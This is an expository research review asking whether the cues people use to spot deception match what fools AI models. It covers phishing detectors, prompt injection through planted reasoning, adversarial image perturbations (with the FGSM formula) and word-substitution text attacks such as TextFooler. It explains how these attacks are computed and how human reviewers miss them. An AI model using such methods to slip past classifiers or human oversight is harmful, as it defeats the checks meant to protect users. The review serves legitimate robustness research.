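# When the features humans use to spot deception differ from what fools models

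## What it would mean for human suspicion to predict model failure

Suspicion here means a person's judgement of how likely it is that an item, such as a picture, email, web page or instruction, is deceptive or has been tampered with. People who supervise AI systems rely on this judgement, but it helps them only to the extent that the items people find suspicious are also the ones that make models fail. Two findings give reason to doubt that they are. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found that people notice added typos on a phishing page more readily than other alterations. Yet every lab-made page the participants saw had already evaded an automated detector. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied fake passages of reasoning planted in a model's input. Rewording these passages to remove their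 characteristic style, while keeping the argument, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues call the change "nearly invisible to humans", based on their own impression rather than ratings they collected.

### The attacks and the systems they are aimed at

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, for instance by shifting pixels or swapping a word. Phishing uses messages or pages that imitate a trusted sender to get passwords, money or data. It targets people, though the message usually has to pass a filter first. A dark pattern is an interface designed to steer users into choices they did not intend, such as a subscription that is much harder to cancel than to start. Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, such as a web page or file, that the model then treats as an instruction.

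A detector is a model that labels content as malicious or harmless, and it fails when it gives the wrong label. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, and it fails when it takes an action the attacker wants, such as sending a file or paying an invoice. For both, susceptibility (or attack success rate) is how often the model does what the attacker wants when given an item. The attacker usually wants a detector to label the item harmless.

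### Four things that studies measure

Rated suspicion and the human detection rate are often confused. Rated suspicion is a score for an item. *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)* (Hakim, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) had 97 undergraduates each rate 160 emails from 1 (definitely safe) to 4 (definitely suspicious), and averaged the ratings to give each email its score. The human detection rate is the share of deceptive items that people correctly call deceptive. It is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, the share of safe items they call deceptive, because someone who calls every item deceptive has a perfect detection rate. In the PEST data, the most suspicious safe email scored 3.26, well above the phishing average of 2.79.

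Whether people are actually deceived depends on what they do, so it has to be measured separately from suspicion. Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, had people decide whether an email was phishing and, as a separate task, what to do with it, and performance differed between the two. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, also recorded perceived maliciousness and chosen action as separate answers. Hakim and colleagues could compare suspicion with real clicks, because an earlier field experiment had sent 84 of their emails to people who did not know they were being tested. Emails with lower suspicion scores tended to draw more clicks, but the rank correlation was only −0.22 (p = 0.048). Some of that weakness is noise, since each email reached only about 40 people and 40 of the 84 emails drew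 no clicks. Still, if suspicion predicts what deceives other people this loosely, a tight link between suspicion and what fools a machine should not be assumed without evidence.

The corresponding split in models is the recognition-action gap. A model may identify an item as suspicious, either in the same run or when asked separately, and still comply with it. A study that asks a language model "is this email phishing?" measures recognition, so its result does not show how an agent with access to the inbox would act.

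### The lens model

Research on lie detection has faced a similar problem for decades. People distinguish lies from truths barely better than chance. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pooled results from 24,483 people and found that they were right 54% of the time on average. People may look for the wrong signs, or the signs may be too faint for anyone to use. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) used the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, to separate these explanations.

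In the lens model, a judge uses observable cues to infer whether someone is lying. Each cue has a validity coefficient, its correlation with actual lying, and a utilization coefficient, its correlation with the judgement that someone is lying. For example, the amount of detail in a story has a validity of −0.20, since liars give somewhat less detail. Its utilization is −0.37, which means judges infer lying from missing detail more strongly than the facts warrant. Across 57 cues, Hartwig and Bond found that the two sets of coefficients correlated at 0.59, so people were, on the whole, using the right cues.

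The cues people name differ from those that sway their judgements. In a survey of 58 countries, averted gaze was the most frequently reported sign of lying in 51. But when people judged whether someone was lying, eye contact mattered little (−0.15), while an impression of competence mattered a great deal (−0.59). A study of suspicion therefore can't assume that people's stated reasons are the ones that influenced them.

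With many cues at once, a regression can predict lying from the cues, and a second regression can predict the judgement from the same cues. If the errors of the two regressions are unrelated, accuracy is a product of three terms:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgements × match between the two predictions

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first term is the weak one. The match of 0.93 should be treated with some caution because Hartwig and Bond calculated it by division instead of measuring it directly. Allowing for the small error correlations found in other fields lowers it to between 0.73 and 0.86. Later simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* also suggest that publication bias and small studies have inflated many published cue effects, in which case the valid signs of lying are even weaker.

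Now put "this attack fools the model" in the place of "this person is lying". A cue's validity becomes its correlation with model failure, and the right-hand side, human suspicion, stays as it was. The mathematics allows the swap. Molinaro and Bolton (2018), in *Evaluating the applicability of the double system lens model*, who fitted lens models to ten people sorting phishing emails by cues such as spelling errors, generic greetings and time pressure, note that the method can also compare two judges with each other. The full equation then reads:

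r = G·M·S + C·√(1 − M²)·√(1 − S²)

Here r is the correlation between suspicion and model failure. M is how well the cues predict the model's failures, S is how well they predict suspicion, and G is how closely the two predictions match. C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained, which covers anything that both people and the model respond to but the researchers did not code.

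If suspicion is a useful guide, r is clearly negative. For example, urgency or bad spelling puts people on guard, and attacks with those features also fail against the model. But r can be near zero even when the model's failures follow predictably from cues (high M), if those cues differ from the ones people use (G close to zero). This problem hardly arose with lies, and better or more consistent human judges would not fix it.

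Researchers can look inside a language model in a way they can't with a human judge. *Represented but misread* (2026) therefore splits the model's side into two lenses in series. The first encodes a text's cues in the model's internal representation, and the second reads that representation out into an answer. A cue can survive the first lens and be lost at the second. In an agent, a cue can also be lost between the answer and the action.

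### A worked example

The simplest measure of the link between human suspicion and model failure uses only whether each attack looks suspicious to people and whether it fools the model. Suppose that out of 200 attacks, 100 look suspicious and 100 look harmless.

| Set of attacks | Look suspicious: fool the model / fail | Look harmless: fool the model / fail | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion is informative | 10 / 90 | 50 / 50 | −0.44 |
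| Suspicion is uninformative | 30 / 70 | 30 / 70 | 0 |
| First set, successes only | 10 / 0 | 50 / 0 | undefined |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes/no variables. It equals the difference between the products of the two diagonal pairs of cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals. For the first row this is (10 × 50 − 90 × 50) / √(100 × 100 × 60 × 140), or about −0.44. In the second row the two products are equal, so phi is 0. The model falls for 60 attacks in both rows, so we can't infer from its overall susceptibility whether human suspicion predicts which attacks fool it.

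With these totals, phi could only fall to −0.65, not −1, even if every successful attack looked harmless, so the plain percentages (10% versus 50%) should appear next to it.

Vision researchers often use a measure related to phi called error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) adapted from a statistic for agreement between raters. It measures how consistently two systems are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If an attack that looks harmless to people counts as a human error, error consistency is 0.40 for the first row and 0 for the second. The sign flips relative to phi because error consistency compares human errors with model errors, whereas phi here compares human suspicion with model errors.

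The third row of the table shows range restriction, the loss of a measurable correlation when a dataset keeps only one kind of item. Once the failed attacks are removed, the model's outcome no longer varies, so one of the four totals is zero and phi is undefined. Of the 60 successes, 50 look harmless, but this doesn't show that looking harmless helps an attack, because success rates can't be calculated without the discarded failures. The same 60 successes could come from 50 suspicious and 250 harmless-looking attacks with a 20% success rate in both groups, where phi is 0. They could also come from 20 suspicious attacks with 10 successes and 500 harmless-looking ones with 50, where looking suspicious is associated with success.

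Yuan and colleagues showed people a lab-made page only if it had evaded their detector. That was the right choice for their question, which was whether pages that fool the detector also fool users, but it means nobody can calculate from those 60 pages whether suspicion predicts evasion. A dataset that favours successful attacks without excluding failures can also distort the correlation, and the distortion is harder to spot because the correlation can still be calculated.

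### Types of attack and individual attacks

A correlation also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose the 200 attacks in the example's first row were of two types.

| Type of attack | Look suspicious | Look harmless | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude scam messages (120) | 3 of 90 fool the model | 1 of 30 fools the model | 0 |
| Planted instructions (80) | 7 of 10 fool the model | 49 of 70 fool the model | 0 |
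| Both together (200) | 10 of 100 fool the model | 50 of 100 fool the model | −0.44 |

Within each type, suspicion does not predict the outcome. The −0.44 arises entirely because scam messages tend both to look suspicious and to fail. With different numbers, the pooled figure could hide or reverse a strong relationship within each type.

The right correlation to use depends on the decision. Someone choosing which kinds of attack to defend against can use a correlation across types. A reviewer deciding whether to approve or stop one email needs a correlation across individual attacks, preferably within a single type. Even then, an average may hide wide variation. In the 25 samples where researchers measured both which cues indicated lying and which cues people relied on, Hartwig and Bond found a combined match of 0.72 between the two, but individual samples ranged from −0.68 to 0.97.

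Ye and colleagues tested a predictor at both levels, but took it from the model's internal activity rather than from human judgments. They measured how strongly that activity represented an injected command as the user's own words. Over 1,000 attempts with varied framings, attack success rose from 2% where this measure was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The relation also held among framings that all declared the text to be the user's. A claim that human suspicion predicts model failure should likewise hold at both levels.

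### Two opposing expectations

One view holds that models should share human weaknesses. They learn from text that people wrote and often from labels that people gave, so whatever reassures or alarms people could have shaped them too. Two papers offer evidence for this. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people rewrote truthful statements to sound deceptive by inserting the cues that theories of deception would predict, and these misled a trained classifier, though its accuracy stayed above chance. On a visual grouping task, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the items that Claude Opus 4.6 got right and the items that people found easy. Some apparent differences between people and models may also come from what each is shown. A chat window separates the user's words from a fetched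 web page, while the model receives one continuous string. In the web article by Ye and colleagues, the writer admits that even he would be tempted to mistake an injected command in such a string for the user's.

On the other view, models pick up whatever predicts the right output in training, including patterns that no person attends to. The effect of style on planted reasoning fits this view well, as do the results of *LAION-C* (2025), which tested image models on pictures unlike their training data and found that error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Greater accuracy does not necessarily make a model more like people either. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the image model SigLIP outperformed people but matched their pattern of difficulty less closely, at 0.53.

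Most of this evidence concerns ordinary errors on hard items. Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail, and those may be the inputs on which it differs from people, so agreement on everyday material could overstate agreement under attack. On the first view, item-level phi should be negative both within and across types. On the second, it should be near zero within types, and could be positive if the features that fool a model, such as a blunt statement that the following text comes from the user, seem odd to a human reader.

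Even a clearly negative phi would not prove that people and models rely on the same cues. *Beyond accuracy* describes similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. To find out which cues each relies on, an experimenter has to change one cue, leave the rest of the item alone, and record how people judge the new version and how the model responds to it.

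## Altered images: what people see and what misleads classifiers

Images suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can control the size of a change exactly, down to one step of brightness in one pixel. They also provided the best-known early examples of the difference between what people notice and what misleads models. An altered photograph that looks untouched can cause a classifier (a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes) to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

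### How an attacker computes a small change

A model receives a colour image as a list of numbers. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which an ordinary file stores as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The classifier uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every class, and a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how quickly the loss would change if each number in the image rose slightly on its own. The list of these rates is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

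The simplest way to use it is the fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The attacker uses only the sign of each slope, moving every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. To get a specific wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and steps in the direction that lowers it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a stronger version that takes many smaller steps and clips the result so that no pixel value ends up more than ε from its original value.

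Goodfellow and his co-authors attribute the effect to networks responding nearly linearly to their inputs. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a model's log-odds for "gibbon" over "panda" are a weighted sum of all 150,528 values, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 1/255 in the direction that favors "gibbon" adds 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds more than 300-fold. Steps of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically shift the log-odds by about 0.015. The two altered pictures would look equally clean to a person.

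The smallest step that a standard 8-bit PNG file can record is 1/255. In the well-known picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon, the change is so small that such a file could not store it, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. A person looking at the picture would see nothing to make them suspicious.

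The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect. If someone ran one attack at several strengths and collected human ratings, suspicion and model failure would probably rise together, making phi positive. People would catch many of the strongest versions and miss the faint ones, some of which would still fool the model.

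### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether the machine's mistakes are as strange as they seem. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of these, they told participants that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to pick the machine's label from a set of options.

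The pictures came from five earlier attacks. Some were abstract patterns that an algorithm evolved until a network labelled them "pinwheel" or "bagel", and some looked like television static. Others were handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small noisy patch near one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading texture, such as an orange that a network classified as a power drill. The networks, including AlexNet from 2012, are now old, but the argument over how to test people on such images is still relevant.

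The table shows two measures from the same experiments. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated or cited the average agreement between participants and the machine.

| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
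|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns (48) | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Same patterns | All 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static (8) | Match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits (100) | The 9 other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch (22) | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
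| Textured 3D objects (106) | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two sets of percentages give very different impressions. With 48 labels to choose from, someone who matched the machine on two of the 48 pictures counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine under this method. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half or more of the pictures. Agreement also varied between patterns: it was at or below chance on 21 of the 48, while one pattern labelled "chainlink fence" did look like a chainlink fence.

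Dujmović and colleagues then showed people ten of the abstract patterns with four labels for each, and varied the labels offered alongside the machine's. When the other three labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the other labels shared some obvious feature with the picture, they chose it 28.5% of the time. For instance, the network was more than 99% confident that a glowing orange curve was a volcano, and the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

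Changing the images affected agreement between people and networks just as much. For each label, the original algorithm had produced several patterns, and networks were equally confident about all of them. Agreement dropped below chance for the patterns that people considered least like the label. Dujmović and colleagues also computed new noise images by a gradient attack on two networks. Agreement on these was at chance overall and not reliably above chance for any single image.

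Random answer options are a good test of whether a picture contains any information about the machine's label that people can use. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue for such sensitive tests using garbled voice commands. Listeners could not easily transcribe the commands, but they could tell them from the same recordings played backwards and could answer simple sums posed in them. Closely competing options are a stricter test of whether the picture points people to one particular label. Dujmović and colleagues picked those competitors by eye for their resemblance to the picture, so the drop to 28.5% partly reflects how tempting they made the wrong answers. The drop shows that the usable information is coarse, such as "something orange and curved", but it does not measure how much people and networks have in common overall.

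Zhou and Firestone proposed that if an attack's noise is visible and fools many networks that have human-level accuracy, people will tend to think the resulting image resembles the target label. In a later experiment relevant to this proposal, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images to which ten networks confidently gave the same label. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on such an image more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the options were closely competing.

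The two groups also disagree about why some attacks mean nothing to people. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture, but attributed this to the limits of eyes and screens rather than to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that changing an object's colour or pose can also fool a network, and that people see those changes but don't treat them as relevant. This second kind of attack may be harder for a human reviewer to detect, because an object at an unusual angle shows no sign of tampering. The same problem arises with altered logos and backgrounds on phishing pages.

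Neither group measured suspicion. Zhou and Firestone's participants knew from the start that the pictures had produced surprising answers, and they had to guess the classifier's answer, not judge whether anyone had tampered with the picture. All the pictures were successful attacks, so range restriction applies here too.

### Changes made for machines that sway people

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether image changes computed to fool networks would also mislead people. They altered photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage so that an ensemble of ten networks would classify each as the other member of its pair. A layer in front of each network blurred the picture roughly as the human eye does. At 32 levels out of 255, the change was visible, but people with time to look would generally still name the original object.

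The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of flickering masks, and pressed a button for one of the two classes. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserved its size and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The control changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the real attack succeeded on 57% to 89%.

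People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, whose first experiment appears to use the same data. Another condition showed that the direction of the change mattered. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it either a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's target class more than half the time.

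Veerabadran and colleagues accept that such a large perturbation may have covered important parts of the animal, which could explain some of the extra errors. When they gave 50 people unlimited time to view the cats and dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on controls.

Their main experiments avoid this problem by using changes of only 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and said which looked more like a given class. In the strictest version, the photograph showed neither of the two classes used to alter it. For example, one copy of an omelette picture might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Across all sizes of change, the 389 participants in this experiment picked the version that matched the question 55% to 57% of the time. At 2 levels they picked it 52% of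 the time. A network that the attack had not been computed on picked it 85.3% of the time.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared people and a network picture by picture, which few other studies do. In three experiments, each with 1,536 items, the rank correlation between how far an item swayed people and how far it swayed the network was 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18. These correlations are good evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but they leave most of the variation between items unexplained.

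Participants said which picture looked more like a cat, and those whose answers moved towards the attacker's label were slightly misled, probably without noticing. To be suspicious, they would have had to notice something wrong. The closest the study comes to measuring this is a control experiment on visible distortion. People found the attacked pictures more distorted than mirror-image controls, but this impression did not account for their choices. An automatic measure of how visible each change was also failed to predict which pictures swayed people. When participants classified single pictures, they made few errors even at 16 levels. In an ordinary review, they would mostly name the right object and have no reason to look again.

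### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* why such faint patterns influence a network so strongly. They argue that the patterns are real evidence of what a picture shows, and that training rewards a network for using them just as it does for using ears or a tail.

They define this precisely for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

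- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0.
- It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change δ that the attacker may make: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and fails the second even with γ = 0.

Suppose a shape feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and the permitted change to the image can lower it to 0.5. The feature still indicates the right class. A fine texture's correlation might fall from 0.3 to −0.2, so that it now indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training will use both features because it doesn't distinguish stable features from fragile ones.

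To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took a training picture, say of a dog, made a tiny change that caused a network to classify it as a cat, and saved the altered picture under the label "cat". They did this for a whole training set, picking the new labels at random so that the visible object no longer predicted the label. To a person, every picture looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on this set classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. The faint patterns added to the pictures must therefore have contained information about real cats. In lens-model terms, they are cues with high validity that people do not use. Ilyas and colleagues add that such patterns need not be the only cause of adversarial examples, since another researcher has built some that do not depend on them.

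People may be able to perceive these patterns to some extent. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that noise was hiding recognisable shapes. For each of 200 photographs, they computed attacks on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the picture per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. Outlines appeared, such as that of a shark, with light and dark reversed. People who saw only the averaged perturbation, scaled up for visibility, chose the correct label from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

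The averaged patterns also misled classifiers more effectively. At a size of about 5/255, they cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while patterns from a single network cut it to 63.3%. Menn and colleagues then split the averaged patterns into the parts inside and outside the object's outline. The inside part reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. The outside part reduced it only to between 61% and 69%, although that part covered more of the picture.

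This weakens the claim that networks and people use entirely different information. Menn and colleagues point out that it also suggests another reading of the mislabelled training set, in which the perturbations may have contained traces of real cat features that a person could recognise under better conditions. But "inside the outline" is a broad definition of a human-identifiable feature, since it counts any pattern that falls on the animal. A reviewer also never sees the average of 2,700 perturbations. The pattern from a single network looks like noise, and it is visible only after someone separates it from the photograph and amplifies it.

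### The size of a model's concept of a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns a "cat" probability above 0.9. Most of these images would never come from a camera. The researchers sample the manifold by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability is high enough.

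They then estimate how many dimensions the set has, meaning in how many independent directions its members vary. One of their two measures is the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

D is the number of values in an image, and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, d is 10.

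For small pictures with 3,072 values, the set for an ordinary network had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class had about 10. For larger pictures with 150,528 values, the figures were over 130,000 and about 20. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave a similar result, and its figure for "a photo of a bedroom" was no different from its figure for a string of random letters. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment.

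When the set of images a network calls a cat extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to nearly every image, so a small adversarial change to a photograph of a dog can make the network call it a cat. In a simplified model with 3,072 values, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set goes from few dimensions to all of them. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had sets with fewer dimensions, and these sets lay further from random starting images. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for photographs.

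The measurement calls for some caution for two reasons. First, every sample begins as random noise, which already varies in all directions. If the network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, the sample is still mostly noise, so the dimension comes out high. The dimension and the distance are therefore partly the same finding. Second, the human side of the comparison uses collections of photographs instead of asking people which images they would accept as a cat. People would surely accept sketches, cartoons and grainy pictures that such collections leave out.

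The basic observation holds despite both points. The set of images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" includes static that would strike anyone as strange and dog photographs with a change nobody can see. How odd an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether the network will get it wrong. Random samples began to look like a horse, a dog or a deer only for the most robust networks and the classes with the fewest dimensions.

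### Are robust models more human, and human-like models more robust?

Engineers can make a classifier more robust by adversarial training, in which they train it on attacked images until small changes no longer alter its answers. Successful attacks on it need larger changes, which people should notice more often. The images that fool the model would then more often be ones that people find suspicious, provided that the model also separates the classes where people do.

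Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four robust classifiers. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each picture. Each classifier's labels matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

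The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. The two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers, so one of them had to match whatever a person chose, and the average across the four was bound to be about 50%. The experiment could have shown that one classifier matched people's choices much more often than the others, but it did not. A fairer test comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is therefore real but moderate, on pictures made to divide models of this type.

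In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether models that resemble human vision more closely are harder to attack. They compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks, including similarity to brain activity and human behaviour, and measured how well each model withstood a standard set of attacks. Average similarity to people was only weakly related to robustness, but some individual benchmarks predicted it strongly, especially those that measure how selectively a model responds to texture or shape. A model's overall similarity to people is therefore a poor guide to whether it will fail where people would be suspicious.

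### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences, have replaced classifiers with a fixed list of labels in many uses, but small changes to a picture still mislead them. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, with full access to its internals. The model converts each patch of a picture into vectors that its language component processes alongside the words of the question. The attack adjusts the pixels of a source picture until its vectors resemble those of a target picture at each position.

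Zhang and colleagues counted a full success only if the model named the target object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there. With changes of at most 4/255, 38.2% of 469 image pairs were full successes, and the model at least confirmed the target in 80.6%. At 2/255, the figures were 8.7% and 35.0%. Video was more vulnerable, with full successes in 35.9% of 128 video pairs at 1/255, where each pixel value can change by only one level. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, gave similar results on images.

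These rates show what an attacker can achieve under favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues fed the altered files straight into the model and did not test whether the changes would still work after compression or on another model. On a third model, LLaVA-1.5, the attack did not converge in the allotted number of steps. Another language model scored all the answers, and the researchers did not check its scores against human judgements.

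They did not show the altered pictures to people either. Veerabadran and colleagues' results at 2 and 4 levels suggest that viewers would still name the original object, with at most a slight bias towards the target. The model's answer may not seem suspicious, because it often blends the two pictures into one plausible scene. After an attack that turned a dog into a cat, Qwen3-VL described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's photograph. A reviewer would probably notice the mistake only by comparing the picture with the description.

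## Reworded texts that fool language classifiers

An attacker can change an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never truly indistinguishable. Attacks on text therefore aim for changes that preserve the meaning and don't look like tampering. Researchers have tested this by asking people whether a computer has altered a text, a question the image studies did not ask.

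### How a word-substitution attack works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe a widely used attack called TextFooler. It needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores. Suppose a classifier is 97% confident that "A clumsy film with a tedious plot" is a negative review. The attack runs in three steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence falls. Without "tedious" it falls to 70%, without "clumsy" to 82%, and without "film" only to 96%, so "tedious" goes first.
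2. It looks up as many as 50 words close in meaning to "tedious", keeps those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar overall, and tries each one. "Wearisome" lowers the confidence most, to 58%, so it stays.
3. It moves on to "clumsy". With "ungainly" the confidence drops to 45%, the label flips to positive, and the search stops.

The numbers are invented, but "A ungainly film with a wearisome plot" is a typical result. Readers would still recognize it as criticism, though the vocabulary is odd and "A" should now be "An".

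On short film reviews, the TextFooler attack cut the accuracy of a classifier built on the language model BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing an average of 16.7% of the words. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports that a newer attack succeeded 97.9% of the time on longer film reviews, against a similar classifier with a built-in defence.

### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler, on classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative. The reviews came from the IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes datasets for films and the Yelp dataset for services. They selected 3,168 of the 25,283 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. Each selected text had at most 50 words, with up to 40% of them changed.

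Each of the 378 participants first saw five altered texts mixed with five untouched ones. For each text, they labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who chose "computer-altered" then marked the suspect words.

Participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered. They had been told that some texts might be altered, which probably raised both percentages. With equal numbers of altered and original texts, their accuracy is about 69%, compared with the 54% typical of lie detection.

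In the texts they suspected, they found 45.28% of the altered words. In a separate task, where they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38%. Random guessing would have found roughly a quarter, since that was about the average share of words changed.

They also gave the correct sentiment to 71.86% of the altered texts, against 88.78% of the originals. Both suspicion and labelling varied a good deal between attacks:

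| Attack | Called computer-altered | Given the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| FGA | 47% | 84% |
| BAE | 51% | 55% |
| CLARE | 56% | 55% |
| IGA | 59% | 88% |
| TextFooler | 62% | 86% |
| BERTAttack | 64% | 71% |
| Kuleshov | 64% | 87% |
| PWWS | 66% | 75% |
| PSO | 69% | 64% |
| Untouched originals | 21% | 89% |

Across the nine attacks the two columns are almost unrelated (r ≈ 0.09). BAE and CLARE raised less suspicion than most, yet readers labelled their texts little better than chance. Both use a language model to propose replacements, and a word that fits a sentence smoothly can easily change its meaning. FGA may have raised little suspicion partly because it changes at most 20% of words, although IGA has the same limit and raised more.

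The more words an attack had changed, the less clear people found the text and the more often they suspected that a computer had altered it. The number of changed words did not affect how often they gave the correct label or what share of the altered words they found. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

The findings on grammar are harder to accept. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people suspected texts with grammar errors less often than texts without them (44.6% against 73.0%). They also report that people saw fewer errors as more words changed, while an automatic checker found more. CLARE had the most errors when people read its texts alone and the fewest when they compared them with the originals.

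All of this would make sense if the analysis had reversed the answers. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means no errors. If the analysis did reverse them, bad grammar does arouse suspicion, as most people would expect. The raw answers are public, so anyone could check this.

### Missing failures and changed meanings

The survey shows that an attack can fool a classifier and still look wrong to most readers. A reviewer who judged like the average participant would block about 60% of these attacks, but would also block about 21% of the genuine reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical where people are involved. That seems too strong, since two in five altered texts passed as human writing, and it doesn't apply to text that only a model processes.

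The survey can't show whether suspicion predicts which texts fool a model, because every altered text in it had already fooled one (range restriction). Participants also gave at most 1,890 suspicion judgements on 3,168 altered texts, too few to score each one.

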